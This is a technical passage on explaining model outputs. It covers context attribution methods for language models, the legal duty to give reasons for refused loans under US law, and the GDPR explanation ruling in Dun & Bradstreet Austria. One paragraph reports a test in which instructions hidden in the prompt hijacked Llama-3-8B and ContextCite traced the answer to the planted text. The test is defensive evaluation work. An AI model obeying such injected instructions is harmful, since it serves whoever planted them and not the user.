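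Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this task *context attribution*. They distinguish passages that caused a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and produces a false statement, no passage supports that statement, but the user needs to see the sentence that caused it.

### Deleting sentences from the prompt

ContextCite, their method, applies the usual surrogate procedure to the prompt. The interpretable features are passages, usually sentences, and each altered copy of the prompt lacks a random selection of them. Let $C$ be the context, $Q$ the question and $R$ the answer already given. A string of ones and zeros, $v$, records which passages remain, and $C_v$ is the shortened context. The quantity to explain is

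$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q) = \prod_t p(r_t \mid C_v, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. The model does not write a new answer for each copy. It only calculates how probable the old one would have been.

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1 but a linear surrogate does not, so ContextCite converts each probability to log-odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, and fits a sparse linear model to $n$ copies with Lasso:

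$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w\cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of passage $j$. Each passage has a 50% chance of staying in any copy, and all copies count equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. The surrogate therefore covers large deletions as well as small ones, but only for one prompt and one answer.

To explain a single sentence of the answer, the analyst uses the probability of that sentence given the earlier ones. This method can miss a source. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so ContextCite may not attribute it to any passage in the prompt.

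In one example, a model answered a question about Antarctica's weather from 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 copies of that text with sentences deleted. Normally, 32 results are too few to fit 98 weights. They were enough here because only two sentences mattered much, and the number of copies Lasso needs grows roughly with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of passages that matter and $d$ is the total number of passages.

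### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the comprehensiveness measure described earlier, applied to the $k$ highest-scoring passages and on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without its top } k \text{ passages}, Q)$$

The *linear datamodeling score* uses random deletions. It adds up the scores of the passages that remain after each deletion, then measures the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. An explanation can score 1 by putting the deletions in the right order, even if it gets the size of their effects wrong.

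ContextCite was tested on two question-answering data sets and one news-summarization data set, with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 queries, each omitting some passages, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, textual similarity and *leave-one-out*, which deletes one passage at a time. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, since by definition it finds the most damaging single deletion, but leave-one-out needs a query for every passage. ContextCite needs about a fifth as many queries on Wikipedia articles averaging 166 sentences, and about the same number on news articles averaging 32.

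Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring passages and asked whether its answer followed from them. Its probability of replying "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it had the whole context. They tested this on 1,000 questions each from the data sets Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require information from several documents.

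Accuracy also improved when the model wrote a new answer from the top-scoring passages alone, even though those passages had led to its original answer, right or wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes finds the right passages but misreads them amid irrelevant text. Removing the other passages cannot help if the model relied on the wrong ones. Both experiments used 256 deletions per answer and compared the selected passages only with the full context. Picking passages by their similarity to the question would take far less computation and might have worked as well.

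In the most convincing test of ContextCite, the experimenters knew what caused the model's answer because they had hidden instructions in the text to hijack it. The attack worked on Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. In two smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% and 85% of the time.

### Choosing what to score

ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, and many companies that sell access to a model return only the text it writes. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore compare several *scalarizers*, which are rules for turning an output text into a number. If probabilities are available, their system, MExGen, uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and MExGen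 compares it with the original in one of several ways:

- The similarity of the two texts' embeddings, either as wholes or through BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity.
- The probability that a second language model would produce the original answer from the new one.
- The odds, according to a model trained to judge logical inference, that one answer follows from the other.

The choice of score can change the explanation. Suppose that deleting a passage changes the answer from "The museum opens at nine" to "The museum opens at ten". A similarity score may barely change, because the sentences share nearly all their words, but an inference score should fall sharply. A visitor who wants to know which passage the opening time came from therefore needs the inference score.

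In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, log-probability ranked the parts of the prompt differently from all the text-only scores. Its explanations also did best when evaluated with the other scores, so they recommend it where it is available. BERTScore came closest to log-probability. But in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more thought the BERTScore explanations were more faithful than the log-probability ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that such a survey measures how faithful explanations seem to people rather than how faithful they are.

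MExGen's version of LIME, C-LIME, deletes only a few passages at a time. It was tested by removing the parts it ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output score fell. On one model's news summaries, C-LIME scored 14.7, against 10.7 for a version of SHAP and 14.1 for leave-one-out, which deletes passages one by one. On question answering, the three scores were 61.2, 59.4 and 59.9. Fitting a surrogate therefore gained little over leave-one-out.

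### When either of two passages would suffice

Passages can also interact, and no choice of score removes that problem. Suppose a prompt contains a page from a museum's website (passage A) and a page from a guidebook (passage B), and both give the opening time as nine o'clock. The model answers "nine" with probability 0.90 if the prompt contains either passage or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The corresponding log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2.

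Deleting A alone changes nothing, and neither does deleting B alone, so leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. Now fit a linear surrogate to the four possible prompts, ignoring Lasso's penalty. The weight of A is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it:

$$w_A = \frac{2.2 + 2.2}{2} - \frac{2.2 - 2.2}{2} = 2.2$$

B gets the same weight, and the constant is −1.1.

| Passages kept | Actual log-odds | Actual probability | Surrogate's log-odds | Surrogate's probability |
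|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.2 | 0.90 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| A only | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

The surrogate gives weight to both passages, 2.2 each, but it wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75. The weights would be the same if the model required both passages, with a probability of 0.90 when it had both and 0.10 otherwise. Only the constant would differ, so a reader who sees only the weights cannot tell which case applies.

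The weights shrink as more passages repeat the fact. If five passages give the opening time, the answer becomes unlikely only when all five are missing, which happens in one of every 32 random deletions on average. Each passage then gets a weight of about 0.28. In a run of 32 deletions, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five, and then every weight is zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a linear surrogate to fail when many passages repeat the same information, and they advise testing it on deletions that were not used to fit it. Such repetition is common because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap, which *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) concedes is a problem for its own Shapley-style method. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a filter that masks one region of a page at a time and discards questions with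 ambiguous results. The filter kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once, but only 37% of those whose answer had a copy elsewhere. A test set built with this filter would make deletion methods look better than they are.

### Surrogates that include combinations

The remedy is to let the surrogate use combinations of passages. Let $a$ be +1 if passage A stays and −1 if it goes, and define $b$ likewise for B. Then

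$$g = 1.1 + 1.1a + 1.1b - 1.1ab$$

gives the correct log-odds in all four rows. The linear surrogate is the same formula without the last term. Here the negative sign on $ab$ shows that the passages are redundant. If the model needed both, the sign would be positive.

The number of possible terms makes this difficult, since 100 passages form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter. It chooses the deletions using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel, and decodes the model's responses to find the important combinations without testing each one. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, and for long inputs it reproduced the effects of deletions up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features individually.

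In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination SPEX found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The match is encouraging, but the annotators marked what a reader needs, which may not be what the model used. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotations are a flat list, not the logical combinations SPEX produces, and that researchers have tried SPEX on only a few data sets.

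SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. The researchers observed that when a combination of features matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. For example, if $ab$ matters, $a$ and $b$ usually do as well. Boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the results of the deletions and extracts the strongest combinations from them.

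On new deletions, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that ProxySPEX does worse when important combinations do not contain important smaller ones, and that combinations are harder to interpret than single scores.

*MaxShapley* (2025) instead handles overlap by crediting each point in an answer to the best source available. Two equally good sources for the opening time therefore share the credit for it, and the second adds nothing to the total. But a language model judges how well each source supports each point, so the scores do not measure what the answering model relied on.

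### Query costs and repeated runs

For a prompt with 100 passages, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 |
| C-LIME, at ten per passage | 1,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |

The ProxySPEX range comes from the sample sizes that Butler and colleagues tested, which were between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ for $n$ features. An analyst who suspects that two passages are redundant can instead check with only three queries, deleting each passage alone and then both together.

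Several later methods reduce the computation needed for explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effects of deletions from the model's attention weights. It performs comparably to methods that need much more computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by querying a smaller model, though smaller models gave less faithful scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates every leave-one-out score to within a chosen error, and the number of queries depends on that error, not on the number of passages. However, even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out method would give two zeros for the museum prompt.

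Commercial models can also give different results when the same query is repeated. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports five runs of each model on 3,270 prompts. The open models gave identical results every time, but the scores of two hosted GPT models varied between runs. An analyst using a hosted model therefore has to repeat the queries as well as vary the random deletions.

Most of the fidelity results above come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a more limited test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite still beat the alternatives.

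### What the model already knew

If a passage has a large weight, and the surrogate predicts the effects of new deletions well, the analyst has good evidence that the answer depended on that passage. A weight near zero is much weaker evidence that the answer didn't depend on the passage. Another passage may give the same information, or the model may have learned the fact in training. If the model learned the museum's opening time in training, "nine" would stay likely with both passages deleted, and both would have weights near zero even though they support the answer.

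To help distinguish these explanations, the analyst can delete the whole context and query the model again. If the answer's probability falls sharply, the passages mattered together, but if it stays high, the model could have answered without them. The surrogate's constant is a poor substitute for this query, since it implied a probability of 0.25 for the museum prompt when the true figure was 0.10.

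Even then, deletion shows only what the model could have done without the context. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deletion can separate claims drawn from the prompt from claims drawn from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and deleting the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, with 64 deletions per claim on the model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51, indistinguishable from chance. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, whichever source it used. Memory then acts as another copy of the fact, which changing the prompt cannot delete.

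*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to label each of $k$ passages as a source of the answer or as something the model already knew. A passage counts as a source if it accounts for at least $1/k$ of the total drop in likelihood. The shares add up to one, so at least one passage qualifies whenever any deletion lowers the likelihood. The rule can therefore credit the prompt for an answer that the model would almost certainly have given without it.

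## Giving reasons for a refused loan under United States law

A United States lender explaining why it refused an application has less choice than an analyst writing for a developer, who can decide how long the explanation should be and what it should compare. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and since Congress amended it in 1976, lenders have also had to give refused applicants their reasons, which they do in an *adverse action notice*. "Adverse action" also covers closing an account, making its terms worse and refusing to raise a credit limit.

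Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the notice must contain. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it can give the reasons in the notice or tell her that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender then has 30 days to give them, according to the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

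Congress had two main purposes in requiring lenders to give reasons, and a false reason defeats both. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less willing to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records.

### What the notice has to contain

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. In its official *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

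A sparse explanation with $K$ set to four therefore has an acceptable length and more detail than the notice needs. The harder requirement is that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. For example, it must state "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

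A lender that relies on a surrogate can break this rule by citing a factor that the model never scored. Rudin objected to the race-based account of COMPAS for this kind of mistake, and a lender can largely avoid it by varying the model's own inputs independently. A surrogate can also omit a principal reason, which is harder to prevent. In a notice that only names factors, an error in the size of a weight matters only if it changes which factors are listed. An error in the sign is more serious, because the lender might cite a factor that helped the applicant.

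The surrogate also has to imitate the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a model passes an application and a loan officer then rejects it, the CFPB's comments require the reasons to come from the officer's review, so a surrogate fitted to the model's score would explain a test that the applicant had passed. If the score falls in a middle band and the officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender automatically rejects everyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, which a surrogate fitted to the score might leave out.

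The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. Those factors explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B includes sample forms with common reasons to tick, but ticking the closest one is not enough if the lender based its decision on something else.

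### Where the rules stand

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In an endnote, it acknowledged that some lenders use after-the-fact explanations, a category that includes LIME, but noted that these only approximate a model. The circular did not ban such methods, but lenders that use them "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which the bureau warned might be impossible for less interpretable models.

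A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the sample forms. In the passage Compliance Alliance reproduces, the bureau said that overly broad or vague reasons do not comply with the law.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought gave general reasons for all 67 withdrawals and raised no specific objection to either circular. He wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". The bureau also planned to limit its enforcement to what statutes require, although other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

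The circulars had interpreted an existing duty, which is still in force. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ends liability for *disparate impact*, which arises when a neutral policy has unjustified unequal effects on protected groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and adds conditions for lending programmes aimed at particular groups. These changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

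Shanklin and colleagues point out that the 2026 rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Notices mainly discourage disparate treatment, so they still serve their original purpose. A lender that uses a surrogate can no longer treat the endnote as current guidance, but it must still give accurate reasons, and it can hardly know whether they are accurate without testing the surrogate.

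### The official methods for choosing reasons

The CFPB's comments describe two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The two methods differ in whether the average covers all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the passing score. A lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

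Take an invented scorecard with a passing score of 128. The applicant has 72 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 42 | 22 | 46 | 26 |
| Credit utilisation | 15 | 29 | 14 | 45 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 12 | 28 | 16 | 29 | 17 |
| Length of history | 25 | 31 | 6 | 34 | 9 |

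Credit utilisation is the share of her available credit that she is using, and inquiries are checks that lenders make on her file when she applies for credit. If the notice gives two reasons, the first method names payment history and inquiries, while the second names utilisation and payment history. Both lists are legally acceptable, so a refusal need not have a single correct list of reasons, even when the lender can read every number in its model.

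These methods need a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides one because it adds up points, but a neural network or a set of boosted trees does not. A lender using one of these models has to divide the result among the factors some other way, and might use a surrogate or Shapley values.

### How a good local fit can omit a reason

A linear surrogate's weights are not yet reasons. For a model that is linear in its inputs, factor $k$ contributes

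$$E_k = b_k\,(x_k^D - x_k^A)$$

to the difference between the declined applicant $D$ and an approved reference applicant $A$, where $b_k$ is the model's slope for that factor. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, give this formula as the easy case.

Suppose a model's log-odds of default rise by 0.9 for each late payment and by 0.04 for each percentage point of utilisation. The declined applicant has one late payment and 85% utilisation, while the reference has none and 30%. Late payments contribute 0.9 to the gap in log-odds, and utilisation contributes 0.04 × 55 = 2.2. A lender that ranked the factors by slope would put late payments first, although utilisation contributes more than twice as much. Ranking by slope also depends on the units. If the lender recorded utilisation as a fraction, the slope for utilisation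 would be 4 and utilisation would rank first.

Multiplying the slope by the gap between the declined and approved applicants works only if the slope stays the same between them. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, therefore argue that LIME will not work for adverse action when the two applicants are far apart and a straight line fits poorly between them.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model's log-odds rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of utilisation between 30% and 70%, then stay level. A surrogate fitted to small changes around an applicant at 90% gives utilisation a weight of zero, which correctly describes the model there. But the model's log-odds are 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 higher for her than for an otherwise identical applicant at 30%, and that may be why the lender refused her. High local fidelity does not prevent this omission, because the lender must explain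 in the notice why it did not approve her, and approval lies outside the neighbourhood.

The lender can correct this by replacing some of the applicant's values in each copy with those of an approved reference, instead of making small random changes to her record. A one in the surrogate's string then means "her own value" and a zero means "the approved value". In this example, the surrogate would give utilisation a weight of 2.0. The lender still has to decide how many values to replace at once, and that choice can change the reasons.

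### When two factors count only together

Nair and colleagues use Baseline Shapley, a form of Shapley value in which each factor switches from the approved value to the applicant's value. With two factors, the first one's share of the gap between the two applicants is

$$E_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures the factor's effect when the other factor has the applicant's value, and the second measures it when the other factor has the approved value. Computing both takes four queries to the model, and the number doubles with each additional factor.

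Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example where this division produces a questionable notice. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A delinquency (an overdue debt) raises them by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5, each independently. In the formula for a short history, the first bracket is 4 and the second is 0, so a short history gets a share of 2, as does high utilisation. A notice with two reasons therefore names the delinquency and the inquiries.

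Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any factor listed in the notice. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't list it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not apply their example to a local surrogate, but a short calculation of what one would give goes beyond their paper. Let each copy keep each of the four adverse values with probability $p$, independently, and otherwise use the approved value. The model's log-odds, measured from the approved reference, are

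$$f = 4z_1z_2 + 3z_3 + 2.5z_4$$

where $z_1$ to $z_4$ are ones or zeros for short history, high utilisation, delinquency and inquiries. With many copies, equal weights on them and no penalty on the coefficients, the best linear surrogate gives the delinquency 3 and the inquiries 2.5 whatever the value of $p$. The weight of a short history is the average of $f$ when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The difference comes entirely from the first term, which is 4 when utilisation is also high, a proportion $p$ of the time. The weight is therefore $4p$, and high utilisation gets the same.

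| Chance of keeping each value | Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | The two stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Delinquency, and one of the tied pair |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Short history, high utilisation |

The stated reasons change with $p$, even though the model and the applicant's record stay the same. The two joint factors are the stated reasons when $p$ is above 0.75, and neither appears when it is below 0.625. Between those values, they tie for second place, and sampling error determines which one the applicant reads about.

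Distance weights have the same effect. Suppose the lender keeps each value half the time but weights the copies with LIME's exponential kernel, using the number of replaced values as the squared distance. By Tan and colleagues' formula for GLIME, this is equivalent to keeping each value with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. The software's default kernel width could then determine which reasons the lender gives the applicant, because a width below about 0.95 makes short history and high utilisation the two reasons, while a width above about 1.40 excludes both.

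Raising $p$ is not a general solution, because a setting that finds factors that matter only in combination will miss factors that are each enough on their own. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is adverse, so that one is enough, as with the high income and the guarantor in the earlier example. If the penalty is again 4 and both factors are adverse for the applicant, the surrogate's weight for each is $4(1-p)$, or only 0.4 when $p$ is 0.9. Baseline Shapley gives each of them 2.

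The official comments do not settle which list is right, because their methods assume that each factor has its own score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to justify treating the largest shares as the principal reasons. The shares avoid counting the joint effect twice, but the notice does not report shares, and an applicant looking for an error needs to know which factors made the most difference.

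In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by stating all four reasons, which the official comments allow. A real model may have dozens of factors, so the lender could also group factors that work together, as Nair and colleagues' method does for related measures of credit history. Both methods would give a group containing short history and high utilisation the full 4 and rank it first. The notice should still name both factors, because a label such as "credit profile" would probably be too vague.

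### Choosing the approved applicant

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly choose a reference with the best or nearly the best value of every factor, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which is the most favourable reference for her because it requires the smallest change. But the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and a lender may struggle to explain to customers why it judged each against a different standard. Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference, and they do not recommend one.

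Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the boundary. The notice has to tell the applicant where she fell short, and comparing her with an outstanding borrower can direct her to weaknesses that would not have prevented approval. The first official method supports this choice because it uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

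Even among applicants who barely passed, the choice of comparison group can change which factor contributes most to a poor score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to her poor score. They then used the same record and model to compare her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers. Those applicants had an average utilisation of 27%, and revolving credit (borrowing such as credit cards, which a customer can repay and draw on again) now contributed most.

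The second comparison gives less weight to the problem she shares with the people it uses, although it may seem fairer because they are more like her. The first official method averages over applicants near the pass mark, whether or not they resemble the refused applicant. A lender that selects applicants who resemble her would have to show that its reasons are still substantially similar to the official ones. If delinquency and revolving credit both remain on a list of four, their order matters little, because the official comments do not require the notice to rank its reasons. If one of them drops off, the notice no longer tells her a principal reason for the refusal.

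Sudjianto and Burakov also treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. A surrogate that replaced utilisation but kept the balance and the limit would query the model about a record no applicant could have. The lender should replace all three together, but the notice can still give a specific reason such as high utilisation.

Their main subject is *conditional weight of evidence*, a different quantity that a lender might mistake for a reason. It measures how much one factor adds to a prediction of default once everything else in the record is known. Suppose applicants with the same remaining record have a 10% risk of default, and adding this applicant's revolving credit information raises it to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm, 0.81, is the conditional weight of evidence.

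A factor's conditional weight measures how much information it adds once the other factors are known. If a record contains the same delinquency twice, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both have a conditional weight of zero, even though the model may have scored them heavily. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore say that the measure is not an adverse action reason. The law requires the lender to disclose what it scored, even if that factor added little information about the risk.

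### Testing the reasons before sending them

A lender can query its own model as often as it likes, so it can test a surrogate more thoroughly than an outsider could. One useful test is to try the surrogate on an ordinary scorecard, for which the official methods already supply the reasons. If the surrogate does not give substantially the same reasons for a sample of refused applicants, the lender should not use it on a more complicated model. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a scorecard that adds up points cannot test how well the surrogate explains factors that matter only in combination.

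To look for interactions between factors, the lender can replace factors one at a time and then in pairs. With 20 factors, this takes 20 single replacements and 190 pairs, or 210 queries per applicant. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, replacing either short history or high utilisation lowers the log-odds by 4, and replacing both also lowers them by 4, so the two share a single effect. When either of two factors is enough for a penalty, only replacing both has any effect. These queries show which important factors a short list would leave out, but they don't determine which reasons the lender should state. Finding effects that depend on three or more factors would take further queries.

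The lender also needs to check that repeated runs agree, because otherwise two applicants with identical records could receive different reasons.

The research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools for producing these notices in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria to assess the reasons. Since measures of fidelity can disagree about the same explanation, a lender choosing a tool should ask which criterion it met. A tool that accurately predicts the effect of small changes could still have failed to explain the refusal of the applicant on the flat part of the utilisation curve.

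These tests rely on the lender wanting accurate reasons. Shanklin and colleagues warn that, unless explanations are required to be faithful, a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. A modeller can also make an explanation hide a sensitive feature, so a regulator who suspects discrimination needs access to the model and its inputs as well as the notices.

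## Explaining automated decisions under European and French law

In the United States, a lender's notice refusing credit must name the principal factors behind the decision but does not have to explain how they counted against the applicant. European law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by computers without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 generally gives that person the right to have a human intervene, to express her view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". French law goes further for decisions by public authorities and comes close to requiring them to disclose the calculation itself.

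### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU tells national courts how to interpret EU law but leaves them to decide the dispute. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells such assessments.

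CK sought her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet rather than from the phone operator. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. According to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), a score counts as one when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic to CK. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score.

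CK won that case but still did not get her explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had given her nothing new. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
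- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received showed that she had very good credit, yet in the actual assessment she had been judged not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month.

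### What the court requires

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must give a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used someone's personal data to reach a result. The judges relied mainly on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

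The judges also ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, although the judges did not forbid including it in a fuller explanation. A company must still explain its system even if the system is complex.

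One passage looks especially helpful to companies. For profiling like that in CK's case, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Arthur Cox reads this to mean that such a statement may be sufficient. That reading is possible but risky to rely on, because the judges then required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles behind CK's actual result, including why it differed from the result the company had given her. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that information about changes "could in particular be appropriate". It also says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how.

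A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. CK therefore has no automatic right to see the expert's list of other people's scores, but an authority or a court can examine it and decide what to pass on.

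### Testing LIME on a rule that fits in a paragraph

A surrogate's omissions are easiest to see when the real procedure is known. Suppose a French town uses a computer to decide which children get a nursery place. A child receives 30 points if both parents work, and 3 points for each month on the waiting list, up to 8 months. The computer then halves the total if the family lives outside the town. A child needs 40 points to get a place.

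One family has two working parents, has waited 11 months and lives outside the town. Its score is

$$\frac{30 + 3 \times 8}{2} = 27$$

and the computer refuses it a place.

To explain this with a local surrogate, an analyst makes copies of the application and in each replaces some of the family's details with reference values: one working parent, no time on the waiting list and an address in the town. There are eight combinations, including the original. The table gives the surrogate's weights in two cases. In the first, all eight combinations count equally, as with a very wide kernel. In the second, only the original and the three copies with a single change count, as with a very narrow kernel.

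| Feature | What the rule does | Weight with a wide kernel | Weight with a narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents work | Adds 30 | +22.5 | +15 |
| 11 months on the list | Adds 3 a month, for 8 months at most | +18 | +12 |
| Address outside the town | Halves the total | −13.5 | −27 |

The first surrogate fits the eight scores well, with an R² of 0.92. The second fits its four scores exactly, as a linear model with three weights and a constant always can. But none of the six weights appears in the town's rule, and a reader could not tell from either column that the computer halves anything or stops counting after eight months.

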